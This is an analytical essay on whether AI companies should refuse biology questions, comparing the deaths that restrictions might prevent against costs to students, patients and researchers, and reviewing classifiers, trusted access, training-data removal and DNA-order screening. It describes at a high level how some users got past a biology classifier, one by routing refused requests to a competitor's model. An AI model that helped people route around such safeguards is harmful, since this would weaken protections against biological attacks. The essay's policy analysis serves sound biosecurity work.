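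The people in this dispute at least had records of laboratory accidents. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, points out that deliberate misuse is harder to estimate because it depends on what hostile people decide to do. The inequality for AI also multiplies several uncertain numbers. If one person sets H, s, (1 − a) and e each ten times higher than another, their answers differ by a factor of 10,000, even though each choice might look defensible. A company should therefore publish each input separately, so that critics can see which one produces the result.

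### What an extreme value of H can justify

Withholding general knowledge breaks even only when H is near the top of its range, so the case for it depends on the least certain number in the calculation. If H follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 12,000 and the same spread as Righetti's results, it has roughly a 4% chance of exceeding 241,000, the break-even value for withholding general knowledge, and about a 99% chance of exceeding 230, the break-even value for withholding high-risk detail.

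The extreme values of H matter despite their 4% probability because they supply nearly half of this distribution's mean. Uncertainty about H raises the mean from 12,000 to 50,000. If researchers established that H was exactly 12,000, the expected benefit of withholding general knowledge would fall from about $104 million to $25 million. Uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for restriction, and a critic cannot dismiss that case merely by saying that nobody knows the true number.

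The mean already weights extreme values by their probability. A supporter of the restriction who sets H to 300,000 treats an outcome that has a few per cent chance of happening as certain. If H is set to the mean, the restriction's benefit is about a fifth of the loss it causes.

Mueller and Stewart faced the same problem with nuclear terrorism, one of the few scenarios in which the extra security spending might have paid for itself. They argued that anyone who thought a nuclear attack likely enough to justify that spending should direct it to preventing nuclear attacks, not to general protection. The equivalent in biology is to guard high-risk detail more closely. When H is 12,000, each additional percentage point of e for high-risk detail prevents 36 deaths a year, compared with three for the entire block on general knowledge. Both figures rise in proportion to H, so improving the classifier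 by one point prevents 12 times as many deaths as the block, however dangerous AI turns out to be.

The same figures show how much protection a broad block must add as a safety margin to be worthwhile. Each percentage point of e for high-risk detail is worth about $300 million a year. If blocking harmless questions raised e from 70% to 71.6%, the gain would cover the remaining cost of the block even with H at 12,000. Anthropic's safety margin could therefore have been worthwhile in June 2026, although the knowledge it withheld was nearly harmless. Anthropic said its narrower August classifier still "generally" caught dangerous content, but that is too vague to rule out a difference of 1.6 points.

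## Choosing a rule for weighing many small costs against a rare catastrophe

The break-even calculation adds every loss together, so enough wasted minutes can outweigh a death. Many people reject this method. Some would give a possible catastrophe more weight than its average toll, and others deny that any number of trivial losses can outweigh a life. The table applies four rules to the earlier illustrative figures. In those figures, withholding general knowledge prevents 3 deaths a year and costs $500 million, while withholding high-risk detail prevents 2,520 and costs $400 million.

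| Rule | General knowledge | High-risk detail |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all gains and losses, weighted by probability (expected value) | Allow | Withhold |
| Give deaths in a catastrophe extra weight | Withhold only if each counts 5 to 20 times as much as usual | Withhold |
| Accept no added risk of catastrophe for the sake of ordinary benefits | Withhold | Withhold |
| Ignore losses too small to compare with a death | Withhold, if the block costs people only time | Withhold |

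All four rules favour withholding high-risk detail, so the choice between them matters only for general knowledge.

### Extra weight for the worst case

The best-known alternative to adding up all the costs and benefits is the precautionary principle. In its strong form, it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even when nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected this version as "literally paralyzing", because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. It would forbid a company from answering biology questions, since that may help an attacker, and also from refusing to answer them, since that may slow a vaccine.

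In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended a narrower rule of guarding against the worst case only where a catastrophe could happen. His three reasons for this rule support restrictions on biology to different degrees.

One argument for going beyond expected value is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. A company can correct for this by using the mean of H instead of the median, but the benefit of withholding general knowledge is still only about a fifth of the cost. This argument supports calculating expected value properly but gives no reason to go beyond it.

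Sunstein also worried that politicians delay precautions when the burdens come now and the benefits come much later. AI companies face pressure both to block less and to block more. A company that blocks too much loses customers, but people would blame it for an attack planned with its model, and nobody will blame it for wasting a minute of a student's time.

His remaining argument rests on the distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can't. H lies somewhere between the two. Forecasters did give probabilities, but many of their answers differed by a factor of 200 or more. Maximin, a common rule for real uncertainty, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied strictly, it doesn't favor either choice here, because the worst outcome is an enormous epidemic whether or not the company withholds anything.

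A company could instead multiply the weight it gives each death in a catastrophe. The benefits of withholding general knowledge then equal the harms if the multiplier is about 20 with H at 12,000, or about 5 with H at its mean of 50,000. Someone who particularly fears catastrophes might accept a multiplier of five. But the same multiplier has to apply to any catastrophe that the restriction makes worse. If we assume that natural pandemics kill an average of 200,000 people a year, the equivalent of one that kills ten million every fifty years, then raising that toll by one part in 67,000 would cancel the benefit of withholding general knowledge, which saves three lives a year. The restriction could do this by hampering nurses, health officials and the public, and the effect would be too small to measure. A rule that counts only catastrophes therefore can't be used to determine whether this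 restriction helps. Withholding high-risk detail would have to raise the toll by about 1.3% to cancel its benefit, which is unlikely unless the block seriously hinders vaccine laboratories.

The strictest rule allows no increase in the risk of catastrophe in exchange for ordinary benefits. It would require withholding a lesson on enzymes whenever s was above zero, and closing university biology departments, which train far more capable people than a chatbot does. Most supporters of precaution want to allow some trade-offs, but *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which illustrate how difficult it is to combine either with any such trade-off. Defenders can reject the rationality conditions that the proofs assume, or limit the principle to certain situations.

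The legal scholar Gregory Keating takes a more moderate position in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*. He argues that avoiding serious physical harm has priority over providing benefits, because such harm takes away a person's ability to pursue almost any aim. On this view, a safety standard can be reasonable even if it is stricter than cost-benefit analysis would allow. That could justify some net loss to students. It gives weaker support to restrictions that harm patients, because someone who dies waiting for a treatment loses as much as someone who dies in an epidemic.

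### Whether enough small losses can outweigh a death

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that enough small harms can outweigh a death. He builds a chain of comparisons in which one death is less bad than a large enough number of mutilations, which are less bad than an even larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and mild sprains to mild headaches. If "less bad than" is transitive (if A is less bad than B, and B than C, then A is less bad than C), one death is less bad than some finite number of mild headaches.

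People who reject the conclusion have to dispute some part of the chain. They can say that death is worse than any number of lesser harms, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds incredible. They can deny that "worse than" is transitive, but Norcross finds transitivity far more plausible than the intuition it threatens. Or they can doubt that the chain reaches harms as small as headaches, since its steps might keep shrinking.

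Norcross adds that most people already accept this kind of trade. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one, even though faster driving brings mostly convenience. He considers several ways this might differ from his headache case, and some of them also apply to biology. One possible objection is that road users benefit from the system that endangers them, whereas the victims of an epidemic may never have used a chatbot. But Norcross points out that pollution from faster driving also kills people who never go near a car.

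Opponents usually defend some form of limited aggregation, which Liao and Lim (2024) describe in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* as the view that we should sometimes, but not always, satisfy the largest total of competing claims. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposed the principle Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and the decision-maker should satisfy the greatest total of the claims that count.

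In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) decides which claims are strong enough by asking what a person could decently put ahead of a stranger's life. On his view, people may spend their own money to prevent their own paraplegia, even if the same money would have saved a stranger from dying, but they may not do this to prevent a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% agreed with both conclusions. Another 4% agreed with Norcross that both harms could outweigh a death, and 31% thought that neither could. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative.

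Voorhoeve's principle seems to reverse the conclusion about general knowledge and favor withholding it. No student could decently ask a stranger to die to save them a minute, so the principle gives no weight to a billion lost minutes, and preventing the three deaths takes priority. But the same reasoning would support ever lower speed limits, as long as each reduction saved a life and drivers lost only time.

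### Why the dispute decides less than it seems to

Blocked requests may cause deaths as well as waste time. A filter might block 56 million health messages a year, according to an earlier estimate. If one in 19 million of these blocks led to a death, because a patient sought treatment too late or a doctor missed a drug interaction, the filter would cause about three deaths a year, as many as withholding general knowledge prevents. When lives are at stake on both sides, Norcross and Voorhoeve both advise saving the larger number. The remaining disagreement is about medicine and epidemics, so a philosophical argument cannot settle it.

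Probability also complicates the comparison. Voorhoeve limits his argument to choices with certain outcomes and to harms with natural causes, while a restriction on biology only changes the chance of a deliberate attack. Three fewer deaths a year, spread over eight billion people, lower each person's yearly risk by about one in 2.7 billion. People take far larger risks to save a minute in traffic. If the strength of a claim depends on what each person can expect to gain before anyone knows who the victims will be, the student's claim to a minute is stronger than anyone's claim to this protection. The victims have the strongest claims if what matters is how much they eventually lose. Limited aggregation therefore gives opposite verdicts on withholding general knowledge, depending on which measure is used. Withholding high-risk detail lowers each person's risk by about one in three million,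 and a person might reasonably accept a minor inconvenience for that.

In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues that one death is better than five million people each having a headache for a day. He reasons that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. He thinks most people would also agree that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have the headache. A critic can reply that people may accept a small risk for their own benefit without accepting one imposed by somebody else. This objection matters for AI because the people who ask biology questions don't choose the risk to themselves or to everyone else.

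### Information hazards and the costs of secrecy

The standard terms in the case for withholding knowledge come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information might be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. Even published information can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because an attacker has many options to search through and anyone who points out the most promising ones shortens the search.

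Attention hazards weaken the common reply that everything is already on the internet. They are a reason to withhold advice about which danger to pursue, but not to withhold an explanation of the immune system.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden information is valuable. A precise classifier has this drawback if users are notified when it blocks a question. Fable's crude filter of June 2026 revealed less about which questions were dangerous, because it flagged school questions too. This favours a broad block, though probably only slightly.

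*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the strongest general argument for caution. Underestimating a hazard usually causes more harm than overestimating it, so uncertainty about its size is normally a reason to be careful. The paper also suggests that people should treat information as high risk only if it adds substantially to what is already widely available, and that the hardest information to find is the most dangerous to reveal. General biology knowledge is already widely available and easy to find, so it is not high risk by either test.

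Whether to withhold information also depends on the kind of attacker. Lewis and colleagues think people can share easily discovered information if there are only a few sophisticated attackers, who probably have it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, some may never find even this information on their own. By this reasoning too, Anthropic's case for withholding the basics weakened when its concern shifted from amateurs to experts.

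Their clearest example of the harm secrecy can do began in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Because no treatment existed, the researchers got permission to publish without the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from potential attackers, but also from most of the laboratories that could have developed a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins, which meant that secrecy had prolonged what was largely a false alarm.

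Openness also helped in another case, though this is disputed. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations reported a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone might apply the method to smallpox. Others thought the paper had helped the security field by showing that vaccines alone might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues would demand a stronger reason for disclosure here than in the botulinum case, because a modified smallpox virus could spread, unlike the toxin.

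### The burden of proof

Supporters of restriction want critics to prove that access is safe, because neither an epidemic nor the release of a secret can be undone. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes how published methods for assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, led to media coverage that spelled out the implications. A journal cannot withdraw an idea after such coverage.

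Supporters of open science would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict knowledge. They can cite a 1985 US directive, which says the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the German constitution, which protects freedom of research. These rules limit governments, so they don't oblige a company to answer questions. But the reason behind them may still apply. Bostrom suggests that the best argument for uncompromising openness is that norms of truth-seeking are fragile and may erode once people allow convenient exceptions.

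The burden of proof doesn't affect the outcome here because the evidence isn't finely balanced. With the other inputs at their illustrative values, there is roughly a 96% chance that H is too low to justify withholding general knowledge, and a 99% chance that it is high enough to justify withholding high-risk detail. Critics could therefore bear the burden of proof for general knowledge, and companies for high-risk detail, and both would meet a demanding standard. Uncertainty about the other inputs lowers both percentages, but only a standard of near-certainty would change either conclusion.

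Another objection is that private companies are making these decisions for everyone. Bostrom writes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes from their access to secrets. A company that restricts the public version of a model and offers a less restricted one to approved customers gains influence over who can do advanced biology, even if safety is its only motive. But scientists are not neutral judges either. Bostrom expects scholars to favour their own fields, and one response he outlines would give outsiders and democratic processes more say.

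A company also decides for the public when it releases a model without restrictions, because the people who might die in an epidemic have not agreed to the release. Objections to private power therefore support involving public institutions, but do not by themselves favour access. Anthropic developed its access programme for biologists with the US government, which gives one elected government some influence but gives patients and scientists in other countries none. Even within one country, democratic approval can be weak. Norcross notes that only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, and that speed limits were not a campaign issue.

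### Whether restrictions are easy to reverse

The argument from irreversibility assumes that a company can easily lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. Fable 5 partly supports this assumption, since Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% within two months of launch. But the block on research biology still applied to unverified researchers in December, although The Next Web had reported in August that Anthropic meant to give researchers access through trusted access.

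Earlier restrictions on research followed a similar course. After Fouchier's work on avian influenza became known in 2011, a US advisory board recommended against publishing it, and scientists faced a moratorium on such experiments. Lewis and colleagues write that the moratorium was eventually "mostly lifted", but that new rules remained for vetting proposals before they were funded. Those rules may well have been an improvement, but they show that a temporary measure can lead to a permanent one.

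Incentives favour keeping a restriction. An executive who lifts one will be blamed if an attack follows, whereas the users who lose out if it stays are scattered and may never know what they missed. Even fifty years without an epidemic would be weak evidence about the true risk, so a company that waits for proof of safety before lifting a restriction may keep it indefinitely.

Lifting a restriction also cannot undo the harm the restriction has already caused. Patients may have died because a treatment was delayed, and laboratories that moved their work to an unmonitored model may not come back.

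Allowing a model to answer questions on a subject is partly reversible. A company that runs the model on its own servers can start blocking the subject whenever the evidence gets worse, though it can't take back what people have learned in the meantime. For general knowledge that loss is close to zero, because people could already learn it from textbooks, so restricting first and investigating later gains little. For high-risk detail, a single answer might be enough to help an attacker, so irreversibility is a sound reason to restrict first.

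## Choosing a narrower measure than a general refusal

An AI company can restrict high-risk detail without refusing questions about biology in general. It can set its classifier to block only that detail, exempt verified scientists from the block, investigate suspicious accounts, or leave selected texts out of the training data. Governments can also require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which helps no matter which AI model an attacker used.

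| Measure | What it takes from an attacker | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier limited to high-risk detail | Direct answers from that company's models | Researchers who work on dangerous pathogens | The request looks like ordinary research, or the attacker uses another model |
| Account review | Continued use of the service | Users whose conversations the company keeps and reads | Banned users come back |
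| Trusted access | Nothing, but it makes the classifier less costly | Scientists with no institution to vouch for them | A dishonest or misinformed insider gets in |
| Removing data before training | Knowledge the model would have learned | Anyone who needs the removed material | Somebody supplies the data later |
| Screening DNA orders | Physical material | DNA manufacturers and their customers | Some manufacturers do not screen |

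### A narrow filter and its gaps

In the illustrative break-even figures, a block on high-risk detail prevents far more deaths than a block on general knowledge and stops 20 million legitimate requests a year instead of a billion. Google's new filter for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that a block can be this precise. But the figures assume that the filter stops 70% of the attackers who depend on what it blocks, and refusal tests cannot show whether it would.

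Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 gives some evidence from real users. Anthropic had built the classifier on its Opus and smaller models mainly to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons. In May 2026 the classifier blocked every exchange related to a grant application for making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. It also kept a researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu away from the company's stronger models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

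The classifier allowed other work, including a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, which Opus 5 drafted in about an hour for a customer of an unauthorised reseller. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had intended the classifier to allow such work because it concerned new compounds with possible medical uses.

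A wider filter on Claude would have blocked these projects, along with the work of anyone who weakens viruses to make vaccines. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can allow the benefits of such research while preventing its harms, because classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intent. Refusing elementary biology questions as well would not make that intent easier to identify.

### Reviewing accounts

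Investigators can examine evidence unavailable to a classifier, such as weeks of activity, the institution behind a grant or an effort to hide a user's location. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. According to the company, most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable dual-use potential, though press coverage presented them as possible causes for concern. The five cases Anthropic described in detail are examples, so neither number measures the rate of misuse.

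The people in those cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It banned the users in the two toxin cases for reaching Claude from countries where it does not offer service. Enforcing that rule is much easier than judging intent. If a scientist in a permitted country had done the same work, the company would have had to decide from the research alone.

The grant application on the mosquito-borne virus had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its operator regained access within days of being banned. The platform's developer had also arranged for a competitor's model to answer the requests Claude refused. Anthropic's report therefore shows that the people the company most wanted to stop made the kind of substitution that the availability discount describes.

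Account review also creates a privacy risk that refusals do not, because investigators can only examine conversations the company has kept. Some of the platform's users reached Claude through partners whose data the company did not retain, and Anthropic now argues that access to advanced biology requires at least basic data retention. Most people whose records it keeps will be patients describing symptoms or scientists with unpublished results, and a breach of those records could harm them even if no investigator reads them.

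The people in these cases wanted Claude's help with planning studies, interpreting data, designing molecules and writing proposals, and at least some appear to have had laboratories and live virus. A block on introductory biology would have taken almost nothing from them, because none of them needed Claude to explain how a virus enters a cell. Even Fable's broad block would have done little about the poxvirus application, because flagged questions go to Opus 5, the model that wrote the application. A general refusal reliably stops only people who ask plainly and accept the refusal, and most of them are students and patients.

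We can learn little about amateurs from this evidence, because Anthropic searched for activity linked to state institutions. Yet amateurs account for most of the deaths in Righetti's estimate. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report a survey of more than 100 national security experts who thought AI's chief threat was to lower the barrier for less-skilled groups and states. But amateurs should be easier for a narrow filter to catch. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, while sophisticated users can make their work look beneficial. Even an amateur who hides their purpose has to ask for the dangerous steps, because they don't know them.

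### Access for verified scientists

Trusted access separates users by identity, so a verified virologist gets an answer that Anthropic refuses to everyone else. Because Mythos differs from Fable only in its safeguards, Anthropic does not have to build a separate system for scientists.

Biologists apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved customers pay the same for Mythos 5.2 as for the public model, $8 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens. The barrier to access is eligibility. Applicants can use the sign-up page, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access*, to find out whether their *organisation* may qualify. Anthropic said in late August that it had enrolled its first participants, but didn't say how many.

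In the same announcement, Anthropic offered its free and discounted subscriptions to principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions. An investigator who passes the verification check can add the rest of the laboratory. Anthropic therefore already has a way to verify an ordinary university group, but passing this check gives a biologist access only to Opus-class models. The company might reasonably demand more evidence before it allows riskier work, but a second check built on the first would probably take a small laboratory less effort than a separate application by its university.

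OpenAI has two main routes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models, while GPT-Rosalind, a specialist life-science model, has its own application. For the general models, an applicant must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The terms also call for:

- channels for reporting misconduct
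- controls on insiders, such as periodic reviews of who has access
- a named person responsible for monitoring insider threats
- notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse

The customer must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if somebody breaks the terms. A pharmaceutical company has lawyers and security staff to handle all this, but a four-person laboratory may not. The permitted uses are broad, however, and include clinical work, vaccine development and supervised teaching, so a university could apply on behalf of a virology course.

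*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the specialist model to business customers in the United States in April and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. It lists Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the customers but gives no total. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another programme, for vetted partners who build defences against biological threats. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the burden on researchers these programmes remove without the number of applicants, approvals and refusals. The complaints on OpenAI's forum came largely from people the programmes were not built for, such as the virologist in Taiwan.

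The break-even figures support strict vetting. Suppose a programme frees ten million of the 20 million legitimate requests that a block on high-risk detail stops each year. At $20 each, this saves $200 million. But each percentage point of e, the share of attackers' remaining help that the block stops, is worth about $300 million. The saving disappears if e falls from 70% to about 69.3%, which would happen if about one in a hundred of the attackers the block now stops became verified users.

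That calculation leaves out deaths from delayed research, the harm most likely to reverse the case for withholding high-risk detail. A programme that admits vaccine and outbreak teams quickly could prevent some of those deaths, which could make it worth far more than the time it saves the teams. The company can also limit the risk by keeping the most dangerous material closed even to most verified scientists, as SecureBio proposes.

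Insiders in a weapons programme are the hardest people to screen out. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom, Anthropic notes, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a scientist could describe their purpose honestly and still be helping to build a weapon. Requiring research to fit the institution's mission would not exclude them either, so a company has to judge the institution and perhaps its government. It will then exclude many honest scientists because of where they work.

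Some biologists oppose any controlled access for specialised design tools. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that nobody has defined which tools would need it, who would manage it or who should qualify, and that running it would cost too much for the academic groups that often build these tools. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers of access, with most tools remaining open. The cost objection is much weaker for Anthropic or OpenAI, which already have user accounts and large security teams, but the objection about undefined criteria applies to them too.

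### What happened when officials tried to limit two papers on bird flu

Scientists and governments tried something like trusted access in 2011. Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had written a paper about its altered H5N1 bird flu virus, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had written another about similar work. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials would share those details with scientists and health authorities who needed them.

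Nobody managed to set up the sharing. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, who would hold the full papers and how to stop a recipient from passing them on. US export control and freedom of information laws complicated private distribution, and the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than partial publication.

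The board reversed itself in March. Its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both papers appeared within three months. One reason for the reversal was the difficulty of sharing the details. Another was that the revised manuscripts were clearer about the danger, and made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Members also considered the papers' value to people watching for similar changes in wild viruses.

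An AI company is in a better position than the board was. It can give answers one at a time, keep a record of them and close an account, whereas one leaked copy of a paper reveals everything in it. Because it controls its own service, it can also start without a new international body. But it still has to decide who qualifies, often in other countries. H5N1 had killed people in Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, where laboratories had an obvious use for the information. Anthropic's programme initially admitted only organisations in the United States, so it would have excluded those laboratories.

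The reversal also shows how hard the boundary is to draw. The same board gave opposite advice on two versions of the same papers, which it read about three months apart. A company that relies on expert panels to define high-risk detail should expect the panels to change some of their judgements, and it needs a way to correct the classifier when that happens.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

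A developer can also remove selected material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on dual-use biology and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models scored much lower on proxy questions for knowledge of biological threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This matters most for open-weight models, because a downloaded copy comes without a classifier and its owner can retrain it. Data removal is one of the few safeguards that can remain in a downloaded model, and it could slow the growth in the knowledge attackers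 can get elsewhere.

The result for harmless knowledge is encouraging, but a small loss in virology, where a careless filter would do the most damage, would barely change an average over many unrelated subjects. The models were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may be better at working out missing facts from what remains. Even the small models could use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the conversation, so a model with a search tool could partly make up for what it never learned.

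Filtering training data can also fail in specialised biological models. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers found that the protein model ESM3 could often reconstruct known hazardous proteins even though its developer had removed sensitive sequences from its training data. Such models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so other controls have to provide most of the protection.

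Removing general biology from a model's training data would be worse than having the model refuse to answer questions about it. Anthropic could loosen Fable's classifier in two months and can switch it off for a verified laboratory, but neither would help if the model had never learned microbiology. A scientist could supply a few missing specialised papers, but not an entire education. Developers should therefore remove only material that almost nobody needs, such as SecureBio's catastrophe avoidance set, and should not follow Li and colleagues' earlier proposal to remove expert-level virology.

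In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type would probably contribute to dangerous abilities if someone trained a model on it. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering had endorsed controls on data to limit such abilities. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, most data would stay open, and the concern is a narrow band, such as datasets linking a virus's genes to how easily it spreads.

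Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that the worry was not about standard versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The framework is therefore not a reason for a chatbot to refuse general biology questions. It also works best for data that scientists have not yet produced, because someone else can download data already on the web and add them to an open model, even if the original developer left them out.

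### Checking DNA orders

An attacker who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs to buy DNA. Manufacturers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. This screening doesn't affect students who only read about viruses, and it still works if the attacker has access to a permissive chatbot, an open-weight model or a library.

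The main weakness of screening DNA orders is incomplete coverage. US rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind the whole private market, according to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*. If one manufacturer fills orders that the others refuse, those refusals achieve little, just as one permissive AI model undermines the refusals of other models. The Belfer Center recommends mandatory screening of every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), along with checks on customers and reports to the authorities when a customer fails those checks. It also recommends a central system, because a manufacturer that sees only its own orders can miss a pattern spread across several firms.

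Matching orders against a list also works poorly for new designs. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls static lists insufficient once novel organisms are relatively easy to design. This weakness is a reason to improve the lists and check customers as well as sequences. It matters less for the known viruses in Righetti's main scenario.

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much such screening, combined with safeguards on AI models, could reduce the risk of a large human-caused epidemic. It asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Under that assumption, the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk rose from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.25%. With both measures in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, so they would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added.

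This changes the H that any further restriction can reduce. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the added risk without safeguards is:

0.0095 × 2,500,000 = 23,750 deaths a year

With both measures, it is:

0.001 × 2,500,000 = 2,500 deaths a year

With the earlier illustrative inputs, withholding general knowledge prevents about six deaths a year in the first case, a benefit worth $49 million, and 0.6 deaths a year in the second, worth about $5 million. Each effective measure leaves less harm for the next one to prevent. The cost to students and other users remains $500 million, because the other measures don't change what they lose when a question is blocked.

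The forecast should not be taken as a prediction for 2026, because the safeguards in the question included a rule that the most capable models stay closed, and no such rule exists. The panel also disagreed widely, so differences between medians are a rough guide. But these doubts do little to strengthen the case for general refusal. The forecast would be consistent with two independent measures that each stop about two thirds of the added attacks. If open-weight models made the model safeguards useless and only DNA screening worked, H would be about 7,700, and withholding general knowledge would be worth $16 million a year. Attackers who use an open-weight model to get past a narrow filter would get past a general refusal in the same way, so a general refusal is a poor backup for the filter.

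### RAND's nine measures

Several recent proposals combine measures that act at different stages of an attack. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) arranges possible safeguards by the steps someone would take to create a biological threat with AI. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues) reports on a workshop that also listed the ways each measure might fail.

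RAND published a roadmap of nine measures in August 2026. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the measures aim to manage access to information, keep attackers from getting materials, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. Public health preparedness counts as deterrence because an attack that doctors could quickly contain is less attractive to an attacker. Unlike refusals, preparedness also helps against natural epidemics.

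The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed" and called for layers of safeguards that reinforce one another. Guerra is more worried about open biological tools and datasets than about the proprietary ones that drug companies already guard, and wants tiered access so that legitimate scientists can still use the data most vulnerable to misuse. Axios notes that even tiered access could slow science.

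A general refusal would add another layer of defense, but a layer helps only if it stops attackers whom the others miss. DNA screening can stop someone who used an unguarded model, and account review can reveal a project that looks innocent one question at a time. Refusing to explain the immune system doesn't stop anyone who has a textbook, and it drives honest scientists to other services, leaving the company with less activity to review.

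### When a broad temporary block is still the best choice

The case for a broad block is strongest when a company has a much more capable model and no classifier precise enough to protect it, as Anthropic said of Fable 5 in June. Biology users are no worse off with the block than if the company had delayed the model, since they would have had to wait anyway. They are worse off than if it had launched the model with a poor narrow filter, so the company has to show that the extra protection is worth it.

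Suppose that a hastily built narrow filter would stop 50% of the attackers who depend on high-risk detail, and a broad one would stop 70%. At $300 million a year for each percentage point, the extra 20 points are worth about $660 million over 40 days. The broad filter costs about $55 million over the same period, even for a service as popular as ChatGPT, so it would be the right choice by a wide margin.

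Both figures grow at the same rate, so the passage of time alone does not make the block wrong, but it would become wrong if the narrow filter improved until the broad one added less than about 1.7 percentage points. A company can estimate this added share by running both filters on the same dangerous requests and counting those that only the broad one catches, and it could let an outside body check the count. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

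A company might also need a broad block after launch, for example if somebody published a reliable way past its narrow filter or investigators found signs that someone was preparing an attack. The block would give the company time to fix the filter, or investigators time to look into the threat. It would protect little if an equally capable open-weight model were already available. It should exempt hospitals and outbreak teams from the start, because a few weeks without access could matter most to them.

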